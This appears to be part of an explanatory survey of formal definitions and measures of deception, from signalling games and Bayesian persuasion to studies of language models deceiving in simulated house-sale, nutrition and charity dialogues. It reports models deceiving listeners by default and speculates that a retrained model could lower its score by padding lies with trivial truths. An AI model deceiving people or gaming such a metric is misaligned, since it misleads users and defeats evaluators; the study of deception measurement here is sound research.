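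There is less evidence on whether a second level helps a deceiver who already has one. In *Lie to Me*, Dias, Reis and Paiva (2013) programmed two versions of a player for Werewolf, a party game in which one hidden werewolf tries to eliminate the other players before they identify it. The one-level version could work out whom its four victims suspected, and tried to eliminate those who suspected it and turn suspicion on others. The two-level version could also work out what the victims thought about other players' suspicions, and tried to blend in by making them believe that it thought as they did. In ten games each, the one-level version won none, while the two-level version won two and lasted 0.6 turns longer on average.

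Dias and colleagues describe these as initial results. If the two versions were equally good and two of the twenty games ended in a win, the two-level version would get both wins with probability 0.24. The versions also used different strategies, so the two-level version may have done better because avoiding attention is a good tactic, regardless of the level of reasoning behind it. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites experiments in which children who were better at lying also did better on story tasks that require theory of mind. This correlation does not show how many levels of reasoning a good liar needs.

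### What a further level gains and costs

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) models deception and suspicion in a game between a buyer and a seller who reason about each other at several levels. The buyer first walks to one of two stalls and takes an apple or an orange. The seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers and sets prices for a second round, in which the buyer has to buy one of the two. The simplest buyer takes whichever fruit is worth more to it after subtracting a penalty for the walk, and the simplest seller assumes that every buyer does this. A buyer who models that seller sometimes takes the fruit it likes less, so that the seller will lower the price of the one it prefers. A seller who models this more sophisticated buyer infers less from the first choice. Alon and colleagues programmed the agents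 only to maximize their own reward, with no separate reward for deception or suspicion.

A simplified version without random choices shows how much each trick is worth. Say a buyer values an apple at 6 and an orange at 4, and walking to the apple costs 5.5 and to the orange 4.5. The seller knows the walking costs and initially thinks the apple's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. As in the original game, the buyer's two values add up to 10, and so do the two prices. The table gives the price of an apple in the second round and the buyer's total gain over both rounds.

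| Buyer's first choice | Apple price, trusting seller | Buyer's gain | Apple price, suspicious seller | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 6.38 | 0.88 | 6.75 | 1.25 |
| Orange | 3.88 | 1.63 | 4.19 | 1.31 |

Against a trusting seller, the buyer loses 0.5 by taking the orange but then gets a cheap apple, and ends up 0.75 better off than if it had chosen honestly. The suspicious seller knows that a buyer planning this trick will take the orange unless it values the apple above 6.75. Taking the orange is therefore weaker evidence that the buyer dislikes apples, so the seller lowers the apple price less. A buyer who foresees this suspicion should still take the orange, but doing so now gains only 0.06 more than taking the apple. In the full game, the amount the deepest buyer can gain also depends on the "wiggle room", as Alon and colleagues call it, that the seller's defence leaves.

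Each further level of reasoning takes more computation and brings a smaller gain. According to Gmytrasiewicz, an agent at level *l* that considers *M* models of the other agent at each level has to solve *M*^*l* POMDPs. With ten models, that is 10 at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. A buyer who can outwit the suspicious seller reasons two levels deeper than one who can outwit the trusting seller, so with ten models it would solve a hundred times as many POMDPs for a twelfth of the advantage. Alon and colleagues cite an estimate that people reason to an average depth of 1.6 levels, so the buyer may also rarely meet an opponent that requires such depth.

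Reasoning more deeply about another agent can do harm if that agent is simpler than expected. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024), overly cautious agents wrongly concluded that a straightforward partner was trying to trick them, and did worse as a result. The paper suggests that paranoia may come from applying strategic reasoning to sincere behaviour rather than from a lack of theory of mind.

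In the fruit example, the suspicious seller's prices bring in about 0.05 less per buyer than the trusting seller's if buyers choose honestly, and about 0.14 more if they plan the trick. The suspicious seller's prices therefore bring in more on average only if more than about one buyer in four plans the trick.

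## When a change of belief counts as deception, and how to measure it

The working definition of deception is deliberately causing a false or less accurate belief. It does not specify what makes one set of probabilities less accurate than another, or what "deliberately" means when the sender is an insect or a computer program.

### If a signal means only what receivers infer from it

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, starts from the idea that words and signals have no inherent meaning. A child learns the word "dog" by hearing it when someone points at a dog. In mathematical models of signalling, a signal's meaning is the change it makes to a receiver's probabilities, which depends on when senders use it. Suppose someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times in five and at a tree once in five. This speaker could be lying a fifth of the time, or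 "dog" could just mean "a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2", in which case the speaker never lies. The second reading fits the models' definition of meaning better.

The essay's main example is based on real fireflies. A firefly enters a new area, which contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes the firefly certain that a mate is there. Then some predators evolve the same flash. Their first victims lower the probability they assign to a predator from 1/6 to 0 just as they approach one, which is plainly deception.

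Over many generations the prey adapt, and come to treat a flash as a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A flash now raises the probability they assign to a predator, so a firefly that sees a predator's flash has a more accurate belief than it had before the flash. The predator still flashes to lure its prey. The philosophers Fallis and Lewis conclude in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that the predator at this stage is sneaky but no longer deceptive.

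The essay argues against that conclusion using an idea from the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who base a signal's meaning on the cases in which sender and receiver both gain from understanding each other. Mates and prey both benefit when the flash means "mate here", so a predator that flashes sends a false message, whatever the prey infer from it. This account allows for lying, but it doesn't measure how much a signal misleads anyone.

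### Skyrms's test and the choice of an accuracy measure

In 2010, Skyrms proposed a test that uses only probabilities and payoffs. A signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if senders send it systematically and it benefits them and harms the receiver.

Fallis and Lewis object that this definition of "misleading" is too broad. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find it empty. Your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). You have learned something true, but the probability of a false location has risen, so by Skyrms's test the empty cup misled you. The test can also count both a change and its exact reversal as misleading. If the ball is under the first cup, moving from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) raises the probability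 of the second cup, and moving back raises the probability of the third.

Fallis and Lewis would instead call a signal misleading if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. Philosophers disagree about how to measure this. Two common measures are:

logarithmic score = ln(probability of the true state)

squared error = sum over all states of (truth − probability)²

Here "truth" is 1 for the true state and 0 for the others. A higher logarithmic score is better, and so is a lower squared error (the Brier score). Fallis and Lewis favor neither measure because both give the same result on their examples. In other cases the results differ. Suppose the true state is A and a message changes the receiver's beliefs as follows.

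| | A (true) | B | C | Logarithmic score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.61 | 0.96 |
| After | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | −1.20 | 0.98 |

The message is misleading by Skyrms's test, because the false state B has become more probable. The logarithmic score improves, because it depends only on the probability of A, which has risen. The squared error gets slightly worse, because it also penalizes the receiver for putting so much probability on a single false state. The message rules out C, which alone would have moved the beliefs to (1/3, 2/3, 0) and reduced the squared error to 0.89. But it also favours B over A, which raises the squared error slightly more than ruling out C lowers it.

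A reader's comment on the LessWrong essay gives a reason to consider more than the probability the receiver assigns to the true state. A seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west. Two thirds of the witnesses want to help, and the rest want to send the seeker in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker then gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3, and walks south, the worst possible direction. The logarithmic score has still improved, because the probability of the truth has risen from 1/4 to 1/3. The squared error over all four directions, however, worsens from 0.75 to 0.89.

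But the squared error also has a fault, because it can rise when a receiver rules out a false possibility. Suppose A is true and the receiver starts at (1/7, 3/7, 3/7). If the receiver learns only that C is false, the new probabilities are (1/4, 3/4, 0) and the squared error rises from 1.10 to 1.13. Fallis and Lewis regard ruling out a false possibility as progress in every case. The logarithmic score always agrees with that principle and the squared error sometimes violates it, so it is hard to accept the principle and remain neutral about which measure to use.

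The verdict also depends on which question the beliefs are about. In the car example, when a dishonest seller calls a faulty car sound, the buyer's probability that the car is faulty falls from 0.4 to 0.0625, which is less accurate by any measure. But the buyer also has beliefs about the seller, so the full true state is "faulty car, dishonest seller". The buyer's probability for that state rises from 0.04 to 0.0625, because the lie is also evidence of dishonesty. The logarithmic score on the full state therefore counts this ordinary lie as an improvement in the buyer's beliefs. Anyone who uses that score must first decide which facts matter to the receiver, which for the car buyer means the condition of the car.

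### Whether the sender benefits

A signal can mislead by accident, so Skyrms also requires that it benefit the sender. This condition replaces intent for senders that have none, because evolution or learning makes signals that benefit the sender more common. Skyrms measures the benefit by comparing the sender's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the true state.

Fallis and Lewis show that this comparison can be wrong in both directions. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, and a fully informed receiver would have left the sender with 0, so the sender benefits by Skyrms's standard. But an uninformative signal would have earned 12, so sending the misleading one is probably a mistake. In another game, a misleading signal earns 5 where full knowledge would have earned 10, so it fails Skyrms's test. However, the sender's only other signal earns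 2. Evolution will make the misleading signal more common, which is the pattern the benefit condition was meant to identify.

They also drop the requirement that the receiver lose something. That requirement excludes white lies told for the receiver's own good, and it doesn't help explain why anyone sends the signal.

Other philosophers compare a sender's use of a signal with its usual use. Gregory McWhirter's proposal applies when receivers know only how senders behave on average. A sender misuses a signal if the true state is more probable given that the signal came from this sender than given that it came from an average one, and some false state is less probable. The car seller who calls every car sound meets this condition when the car is faulty. The probability of a fault is 0.0625 after an average seller says "sound" and 0.4 after this seller says it. The proposal captures the difference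 between the rule the buyer assumes and the one the seller follows. But if every seller lies about one faulty car in ten, no seller departs from the average and none of the lies counts as misuse.

Peter Godfrey-Smith counts a use of a signal as deceptive if making that use more common would undermine the receiver's response. A buyer who needs the probability that a car is sound to be above two thirds would stop buying once more than three quarters of faulty cars were described as sound, so describing a faulty car as sound is deceptive by this test. Fallis and Lewis reply with a game in which the sender could send a misleading signal every time a given state occurs without changing what the receiver does.

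### What else the sender could have said

The examples with payoffs of 4 and 5 suggest comparing a signal with the other signals available. The economist Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, applies this comparison to beliefs. A message *m* is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message *n* that would have left the receiver closer to the truth, in the following sense:

beliefs after *m* = *p* × (beliefs after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × (beliefs that exclude the true state)

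The number *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and *n* must leave the true state possible. The beliefs after *m* are then a diluted version of the beliefs after *n*, with some of the probability moved to false states. An equivalent test, which is easier to apply, uses the ratio of each state's probability after *m* to its probability after *n*, leaving out states that *n* rules out. The message *m* is deceptive if the beliefs differ and no state has a smaller ratio than the true one.

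In the three-state example, suppose the sender could have revealed A. The actual beliefs, (0.3, 0.7, 0), are a mixture of certainty of A, with weight 0.3, and certainty of B, with weight 0.7, so the message is deceptive. Suppose instead that the only alternative was to stay silent and leave the receiver at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The ratios of the actual beliefs to these are 1.5 for A, 1.75 for B and 0 for C. The true state does not have the smallest ratio, so the message is not deceptive, even though it has the same effect on the receiver.

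By Sobel's test, a seller's silence about a broken gearbox is deceptive even though it doesn't change the buyer's belief that the gearbox is good, because admitting the fault would have reduced that belief to 0.

The test is also strict, because it counts any message that leaves the receiver in doubt as deceptive if the sender could have revealed the whole truth and been believed. Even a message that raises the receiver's probability for the true state from 0.2 to 0.9 would then be deceptive. Sobel accepts this result for partial disclosure. The result is more reasonable for a seller who hides a fault than for a teacher who simplifies a subject for beginners.

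Sobel considers using the prior as the baseline instead and rejects it for two reasons. A message could then count as deceptive even if the receiver would have believed the same thing after any other message. And sometimes every available message would leave the receiver further from the truth than the prior did, so the sender could not avoid deceiving. For example, if a suspicious buyer takes even an admission of a fault as a trick and becomes more confident that the car is sound, anything the seller of a faulty car says would count as deceptive. Under Sobel's test, the sender always has at least one message that is not deceptive, provided the number of messages is finite.

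In Sobel's account, as in the traditional definition, a lie need not deceive. Inflated praise in a letter of recommendation is a lie, but it misleads nobody if everyone discounts it. Sobel also separates deception from "damage", which occurs when another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. A lie that fools a car buyer who would have bought the car anyway is deceptive but does no damage. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidelines combine the two, counting a practice as deceptive only if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and has a material effect on that consumer.

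Sobel's test treats all false states alike. If the true price is £5,000, the test gives the same result whether the message shifts the receiver's probability to £5,100 or to £9,000. Sobel suggests that a definition could use the distance between states when they have a natural order.

### Acting on a false belief, and intending it

None of these tests depends on what the sender intended. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) includes intention in its definition of deception, and defines intention through behaviour so that it can apply to AI systems. A structural causal game is a diagram of how chance events and agents' decisions affect one another and the agents' payoffs. An analyst can use it to work out what an agent would have done if part of the situation had been different.

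Under this definition, a sender deceives a receiver if the sender intends to bring about the receiver's decision, the receiver believes a false claim, and the sender does not believe that claim. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it knew the claim was true and would act differently if it knew the claim was false. Philosophers call this acceptance, and it has no degrees. An agent intends an effect if the effect is its reason for acting, meaning it would have chosen differently if the effect were already guaranteed.

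Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the army knows which. It can defend or retreat. An opponent wants to attack only a weak army. The army gains 2 if it is not attacked. Whether or not it is attacked, it also gains 1 if its action suits its strength, which for a weak army means retreating. Suppose the opponent always attacks when the army retreats and never when it defends. A weak army then gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating. It would get 3 by retreating if the opponent were never going to attack, so it defends to prevent an attack. The opponent does not attack, just as it would not if it knew the army was strong. All three conditions are met, so the weak army has deceived its opponent.

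Strong and weak armies both defend in this game, so seeing a defence leaves the opponent's probability that the army is strong at 0.9. Comparing the opponent's beliefs before and after the defence therefore shows no change. The opponent would also have held back if it had seen no move at all. The weak army's defence preserves a false belief that a retreat would have corrected, so it is closer to the gearbox seller's silence than to a seller's lie.

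Requiring intention excludes some cases that a test based on beliefs alone might count as deception. Suppose a submarine crew honestly reports the position of a minefield, but noise corrupts the message and a second crew receives the wrong position. The sender did not intend the false belief. Or suppose a tennis umpire who sees correctly 99 percent of the time calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire meant the player to believe the call but also believed it.

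Treating belief as acceptance makes deception depend on the stakes. In the inspection example, a buyer who assigns a probability of 0.9375 to the car being sound still pays to have it checked. A buyer who knew the car was sound would not, so this buyer does not count as believing the seller and is not deceived until the fake review leads them to skip the inspection. In the three-state example, a receiver who must name a single state and says "B" accepts B, but one who can spread a bet over A and B accepts neither.

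Ward and colleagues acknowledge that an all-or-nothing definition of belief may be less precise than a continuous measure. They also acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions. In the war game, for example, the army defends whether it is strong or weak, so by their definition even a strong army does not believe that it is strong.

### Measuring deception by the listener's regret

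A designer who wants to train a system not to deceive needs a number that the training can reduce. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, propose one based on how much worse off the receiver, whom they call the listener, is for having heard the speaker:

regret = reward from acting on the prior − reward from acting on the beliefs after the conversation

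A speaker is deceptive if the regret is positive, "altruistic" if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. The equation printed in their paper reverses the two terms, which would make helpful speakers deceptive, so the version here follows their explanation. The listener updates beliefs using an assumed model of the speaker, which may be wrong. They suggest that assuming a "naive" listener, who does not expect deception, may be reasonable even when it is inaccurate.

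The reward can be what the listener gains from a task or the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. The buyer in the earlier example gains £1,000 from a sound car and loses £2,000 on a faulty one, and so does not buy at a 0.6 probability that the car is sound. If a lie raises that probability to 0.9375, the buyer buys a faulty car, and the task regret is the £2,000 loss. A buyer who started at 0.7 would have bought the car anyway, so the same lie causes no task regret, although it also makes this buyer's beliefs less accurate. In the three-state example, a receiver who earns a reward for naming the true state would have named B or C before the message and names B after it. Both answers are wrong, so the task regret is zero.

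One objection to measuring deception by its results is that honest advice that turns out badly would count as deception. Suppose an honest mechanic overlooks a fault and calls the car sound. The buyer loses £2,000, so the regret is the same as after the seller's lie. Averaging regret over many cars partly answers this objection. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cars are sound and the mechanic misses one fault in ten. Buyers who follow the mechanic's advice buy the 600 sound cars and 40 faulty ones, and gain an average of £520 per car examined. If a seller calls every car sound, buyers who believe it buy all 1,000 and lose an average of £200 per car. Average regret is therefore negative for the mechanic and positive for the liar. But an honest adviser who is often wrong could still have positive average regret.

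Averaging does not help with lies that happen to benefit the listener. Suppose a seller knows that a car is sound and forges a service stamp to persuade a hesitant buyer. The stamp raises the buyer's probability that the car is sound from 0.6 to 0.73, and the buyer gains £1,000 by buying. The regret is negative, so the forger counts as altruistic, and it stays negative on average if the seller forges stamps only for sound cars. Using belief accuracy as the reward changes this result only if the reward includes the buyer's belief about the stamp, because the buyer's belief about the car has become more accurate.

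Abdulhai and colleagues would accept some of these results. They argue that a literally false statement can bring a listener closer to the truth, so the truth of single statements should not settle whether a speaker is deceptive. This is a good reason to use regret to train a system that leaves people better off, but a weaker reason to use it to decide whether someone is deceptive. The mechanic and the liar differ in what they believed when they spoke, and regret doesn't measure the speaker's beliefs.

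Fifty people rated how deceptive exchanges were, from 1 to 5, so that their judgments could be compared with the measure. Each person saw ten random exchanges from each of three situations: someone selling a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, and two colleagues making small talk. The table gives the correlation of these 1,500 ratings with each form of regret and with the judgments of the language model GPT-4.

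| Situation | Task regret | Belief regret | Combined regret | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

Belief regret matched the ratings better than task regret in every situation, which suggests that people judge deception more by what the listener ends up believing than by what the listener loses. The combined measure did best, but a regression chose its weights to fit the ratings. A combination fitted this way cannot correlate with those ratings less well than its better component, so part of its lead may come from the fitting. The correlation of 0.70 for house sales accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings, while the correlation of 0.37 for nutrition advice accounts for only 14 percent. The nutritionist's lies may have been for the patient's good,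 and regret is most likely to differ from ordinary judgment in such cases.

### Belief misalignment in dialogues between language models

A year later, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, dropped the listener's reward and measured only beliefs. They describe a situation as a list of facts, each true (1) or false (0). The listener's distance from the truth is the sum, over all the facts, of the difference between the truth and the listener's belief. Then:

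belief misalignment = (distance after the dialogue − distance before) ÷ number of the speaker's utterances

In their model, a naive listener assumes that whatever the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε. In the house sale, the house has a garage and a basement but is not big, has no backyard and is not in a quiet neighbourhood. If the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 on all five facts, the errors add up to a distance of 2.5 from the truth. With ε = 0.1, claiming that the house is big raises the buyer's error on that fact from 0.5 to 0.9, and mentioning the garage lowers the error on that fact from 0.5 to 0.1. The total is still 2.5, so the lie and the true statement cancel out, even if the buyer cares far more about size than about the garage. Not mentioning the missing backyard doesn't change the total either, because this listener does not draw conclusions from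 silence.

In the three-state example, the message reduces the distance from 1.6 to 1.4. The message is therefore helpful by belief misalignment, as it is by the logarithmic score but not by the squared error.

The naive listener also treats the facts as unrelated, so it cannot infer one from another. Abdulhai and colleagues give the example of a buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. A false statement can also lead to a true belief, as when a seller calls a small house big and the buyer correctly expects many bedrooms. Abdulhai and colleagues excluded such connections because people would find it hard to judge those dialogues reliably. Their test therefore covers few of the misleading truths that a belief network makes possible.

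In the experiments, pairs of language models produced about 24,000 dialogues. One model played a house seller, a nutritionist or a charity worker, or bargained over books, hats and balls. Its partner was not told to suspect deception. Separately prompted language models estimated the partner's beliefs and judged each utterance. Twenty people then rated the deceptiveness of 60 dialogues, 15 from each of the four tasks.

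| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Net movement away from the truth | 0.788 |
| "Deceptive regret" | Size of belief changes in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Utterances a model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Utterances a model judges false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A model's rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

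"Deceptive regret" here differs from the 2024 regret because it contains no reward and treats a correction the same as a lie. Surprisingly, its correlation is close to that of belief misalignment. If each dialogue counts once, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, so belief misalignment's lead of 0.05 could easily be chance. Its advantage over the deception rating is more convincing.

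Measures that score one utterance at a time can miss evasion. In one dialogue, a donor asks a charity worker about past successes. The worker might claim that the charity has helped 100 children, which it has not yet done, but instead talks about the $50,000 it has raised. A judge looking for deceptive statements may find none, while a measure of the donor's beliefs can detect a false impression of the charity's record.

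Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. Without any instruction to deceive, the models had an average belief misalignment of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper reports that models deceived in about 26 percent of dialogue turns by default. That figure matches the average deception count over the four tasks, which relies on a model to judge single utterances. Belief misalignment was designed to improve on that approach.

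Training a model to follow instructions had mixed effects. For the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, it reduced misalignment in the nutrition task from 0.44 to 0.13. For the larger one, it raised misalignment in the house sale from 0.20 to 0.67, and a version told to be truthful scored 0.75. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the trained models are better at pursuing a goal and deceive when doing so helps them reach it.

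They then trained the smaller Llama model further on the house sale, using belief misalignment as a penalty. It scored 0.11 on misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-trained version, which they describe as a 77.6 percent reduction in deception. Its average task reward was also lower, at 0.40 rather than 0.53. The percentage is hard to interpret because the original measure can be negative, and its definition doesn't include the conversion to a scale from 0 to 1. If they mapped the whole range evenly, 0.5 would mean no net change in the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs. The standard model would then have left buyers about as well informed as it found them, and the retrained one would have improved on that by bringing them closer to the truth.

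The same measure was also both the training target and the test. A model could lower its score by adding true statements about unimportant features while lying about the one that matters to the buyer. Human ratings of the retrained model's dialogues would help show whether it had learned to be honest or only to offset its lies.

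## What a receiver who expects deception can and cannot prevent

No sender can mislead, on average, a receiver who knows the sender's actual reporting rule. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of a claim H after message *m* is P(*m*|H) × P(H) / P(*m*). Weighting each posterior by the probability of its message and adding up over all messages gives

Σ P(*m*) × P(H|*m*) = Σ P(*m*|H) × P(H) = P(H)

The last step holds because the probabilities of the different messages, given H, add up to 1. The receiver divides by P(*m*), the probability they assign to the message, while the average weights each posterior by how often the message really arrives. These two values of P(*m*) cancel only if the receiver has the right rule.

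In the car example, the buyer's average belief that the car is sound equals the prior, 0.6, as long as the seller follows the rule the buyer assumes. If the seller always says "sound" instead, the average rises to 0.9375. The excess of 0.3375 measures how far the seller systematically deceives buyers. For a seller who calls half of the faulty cars sound, the excess is 0.15.

Someone who watches many sales can detect this excess without inspecting any cars. Under the assumed rule, "sound" has a probability of 0.64, so ten sellers would all say it only about 1 percent of the time. But an excess of zero does not prove honesty. A dealer who calls all 400 faulty cars sound, along with only 240 of the 600 sound ones, says "sound" exactly as often as buyers expect. Their average belief is 0.6, but only 37.5 percent of the cars he calls sound are sound.

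Whichever state is true, a receiver who knows the rule also gives it, on average, at least its prior probability. When the car in the example is faulty, the buyer's probability of a fault rises from 0.4 to an average of 0.91. The receiver can still be deceived in particular cases. Of every 1,000 buyers, 40 hear "sound" about a faulty car and assign a probability of 0.9375 to its being sound, even though they know exactly how often sellers lie.

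### Equilibrium and cheap talk

Receivers seldom know the sender's reporting rule in advance, but they can often work out which rule would suit the sender. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. Sobel uses a version in which the receiver's beliefs must also follow from the sender's actual reporting rule by Bayes' theorem, wherever the theorem applies. Models of nested reasoning stop after some number of steps, whereas equilibrium models assume that each side predicts the other correctly.

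Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it affects the sender's and receiver's payoffs only through what the receiver does. The buyer who gains £1,000 from a sound car and loses £2,000 on a faulty one will buy only if the probability that the car is sound is at least two thirds. If saying "sound" led to a sale, every seller of a faulty car would say it. The posterior probability that the car is sound would then be 0.6, and the buyer would refuse. No message can therefore lead to a sale, so the owners of the 600 sound cars can't sell either. Sobel notes that every cheap-talk game has such a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores what the sender says. This prevents deception, but the receiver also learns nothing from honest senders.

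Deception can occur in equilibrium even when messages carry some information. Suppose the seller of a faulty car makes £500 if the buyer accepts it as sound, and £100 by admitting the fault and selling it cheaply. Sellers of sound cars would lose money at the lower price, so they always call their cars sound. In equilibrium, sellers also call three quarters of the faulty cars sound, and buyers accept one in five of the cars that sellers call sound. A lie then earns £100 on average, the same as an admission. If 600 of 1,000 cars are sound, sellers call those 600 and 300 of the faulty ones sound. Buyers correctly believe that a car called sound has a two-thirds probability of being sound, and they break even.

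Each of the 300 liars still leaves a buyer believing that the car is sound with probability two thirds, when an admission would have lowered that probability to 0. This is deception by Sobel's definition. He uses a two-state game of the same form to show that a receiver can be deceived despite having correct beliefs about the sender's strategy. Honest sellers suffer much of the harm, because 480 of the 600 sound cars go unsold. Sobel also describes a model by Morgan and Stocken in which some senders share the receiver's interests and others do not. The well-meaning senders make everyone's messages more credible, which gives the others more opportunity to deceive.

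Sender and receiver often disagree less sharply than this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on a report about it. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the number.

For example, a garage values cars that are equally likely to be worth anything from £0 to £10,000. The buyer wants to offer what the car is worth, and the garage wants the offer to be £1,000 higher. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual offer and the one it wants. If the buyer believed exact valuations, the garage would add £1,000 to all of them, and the buyer would learn to subtract it. The buyer can still rely on a coarser report, in which the garage says only whether the car is worth more or less than £3,000. The buyer then offers the middle of the reported range,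 £6,500 or £1,500. For a car worth exactly £3,000, the garage wants an offer of £4,000, which is equally far from both. For any cheaper car, the offer the garage wants is closer to £1,500 than to £6,500, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

If the garage wanted only £500 extra, it could credibly report which of three ranges a car's value fell in, with boundaries at about £1,330 and £4,670. If it wanted £2,500 or more, it could communicate nothing. With a gap of £1,000, the garage's average loss is about four times what it would be if the buyer knew every car's value. Sobel points out that the ability to lie typically hurts both sides in such games. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

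Lies can be easier to see through when the sender is penalized for them. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) adds a penalty that grows with the size of the misstatement. In its equilibrium, the possible values divide into "undeceivable" and "deceivable" regions. In an undeceivable region, each true value leads to a different report, so the receiver can infer the truth even from a false report. In a deceivable region, the sender gives the same report for every value, and the receiver has to investigate to learn more.

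### The prosecutor and the judge

A sender can also influence a fully informed, rational receiver without concealing or misreporting anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, and the law requires him to report the full result.

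The prosecutor's best investigation always gives the result "guilty" for a guilty defendant and gives it 3/7 of the time for an innocent one. Of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty and 700 are innocent, so 600 get the result "guilty", and half of those are innocent. The probability of guilt after that result is exactly 0.5, which is enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent. Her posterior probability of guilt, averaged over all defendants, is still 0.3.

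The judge gains nothing from this investigation. She would have been right in 70 percent of cases if she had acquitted everyone. With the investigation, she correctly convicts 300 of the 1,000 defendants and correctly acquits 400, which is also 70 percent. A fully revealing investigation would have made her right every time but would have produced only 300 convictions.

Because the judge's posteriors must average to the prior *p*, they cannot reach a level *t* more often than *p*/*t*. Here that limits the prosecutor to convictions in 0.3/0.5, or 60 percent, of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that averaging is the only restriction Bayes' rule imposes, so for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some investigation produces it. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that leaves the judge certain of innocence when she acquits and indifferent between the verdicts when she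 convicts. Any remaining belief in guilt when she acquits, or any belief above 0.5 when she convicts, would lower the conviction rate.

These results depend on commitment. The prosecutor fixes the investigation in advance and cannot alter or hide its result. If he could rewrite results, he would report "guilty" every time, the report would carry no information, and the judge would acquit everyone instead of convicting 60 percent. Likewise, a car seller who commits to a test that passes every sound car and three quarters of the faulty ones could sell 900 of 1,000 cars to buyers who need a probability of two thirds that a car is sound, but sellers sell no cars in the cheap-talk game in which every seller simply wants a sale.

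Few real senders can commit fully to a plan, but other arrangements can have the same effect. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender shows the receiver both the experiment and its result. The receiver responds to any unexpected evidence with an action the sender dislikes, such as acquittal, so the sender never gains by departing from the plan. In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020), commitment comes from repeated dealings with receivers who do not know how much the sender dislikes lying. A sender who lies to a trusting receiver reveals something about that dislike to later receivers and so loses some of their trust.

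### Lie detectors and verification

Receivers may also have evidence that the sender does not control. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector to a cheap-talk game with two states and two messages. The receiver tries to guess the state, and the sender wants the guess to be wrong. The detector raises an alarm after some share of lies and after a smaller share of true messages. If the shares were equal, the detector would be useless and the game would be ordinary cheap talk.

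When one state is much more probable than the other, the receiver ignores both the message and the alarm. The detector matters when the states are closer in probability. The table applies the model to two equally likely states with equal stakes. For all three detectors, the two alarm rates differ by 60 percentage points.

| Detector | Lies that set off the alarm | True messages that set it off | Messages that are true | Correct guesses |
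|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 70% | 10% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 20–80% | 80% |
| Aggressive | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 75% |

Pawlick and colleagues prove that aggressive detectors lead senders to tell the truth at least half of the time, and conservative ones at most half. This is partly because senders fear exposure, and partly because an aggressive detector raises many false alarms, which make the receiver doubt true messages and so let a sender mislead by telling the truth. The receiver guesses no better with the aggressive detector than with the conservative one, although the sender is seven times as likely to be truthful with the aggressive one. The balanced detector, which has equal error rates, gives the best result. Pawlick and colleagues found the same pattern in numerical experiments but left a general proof to later work.

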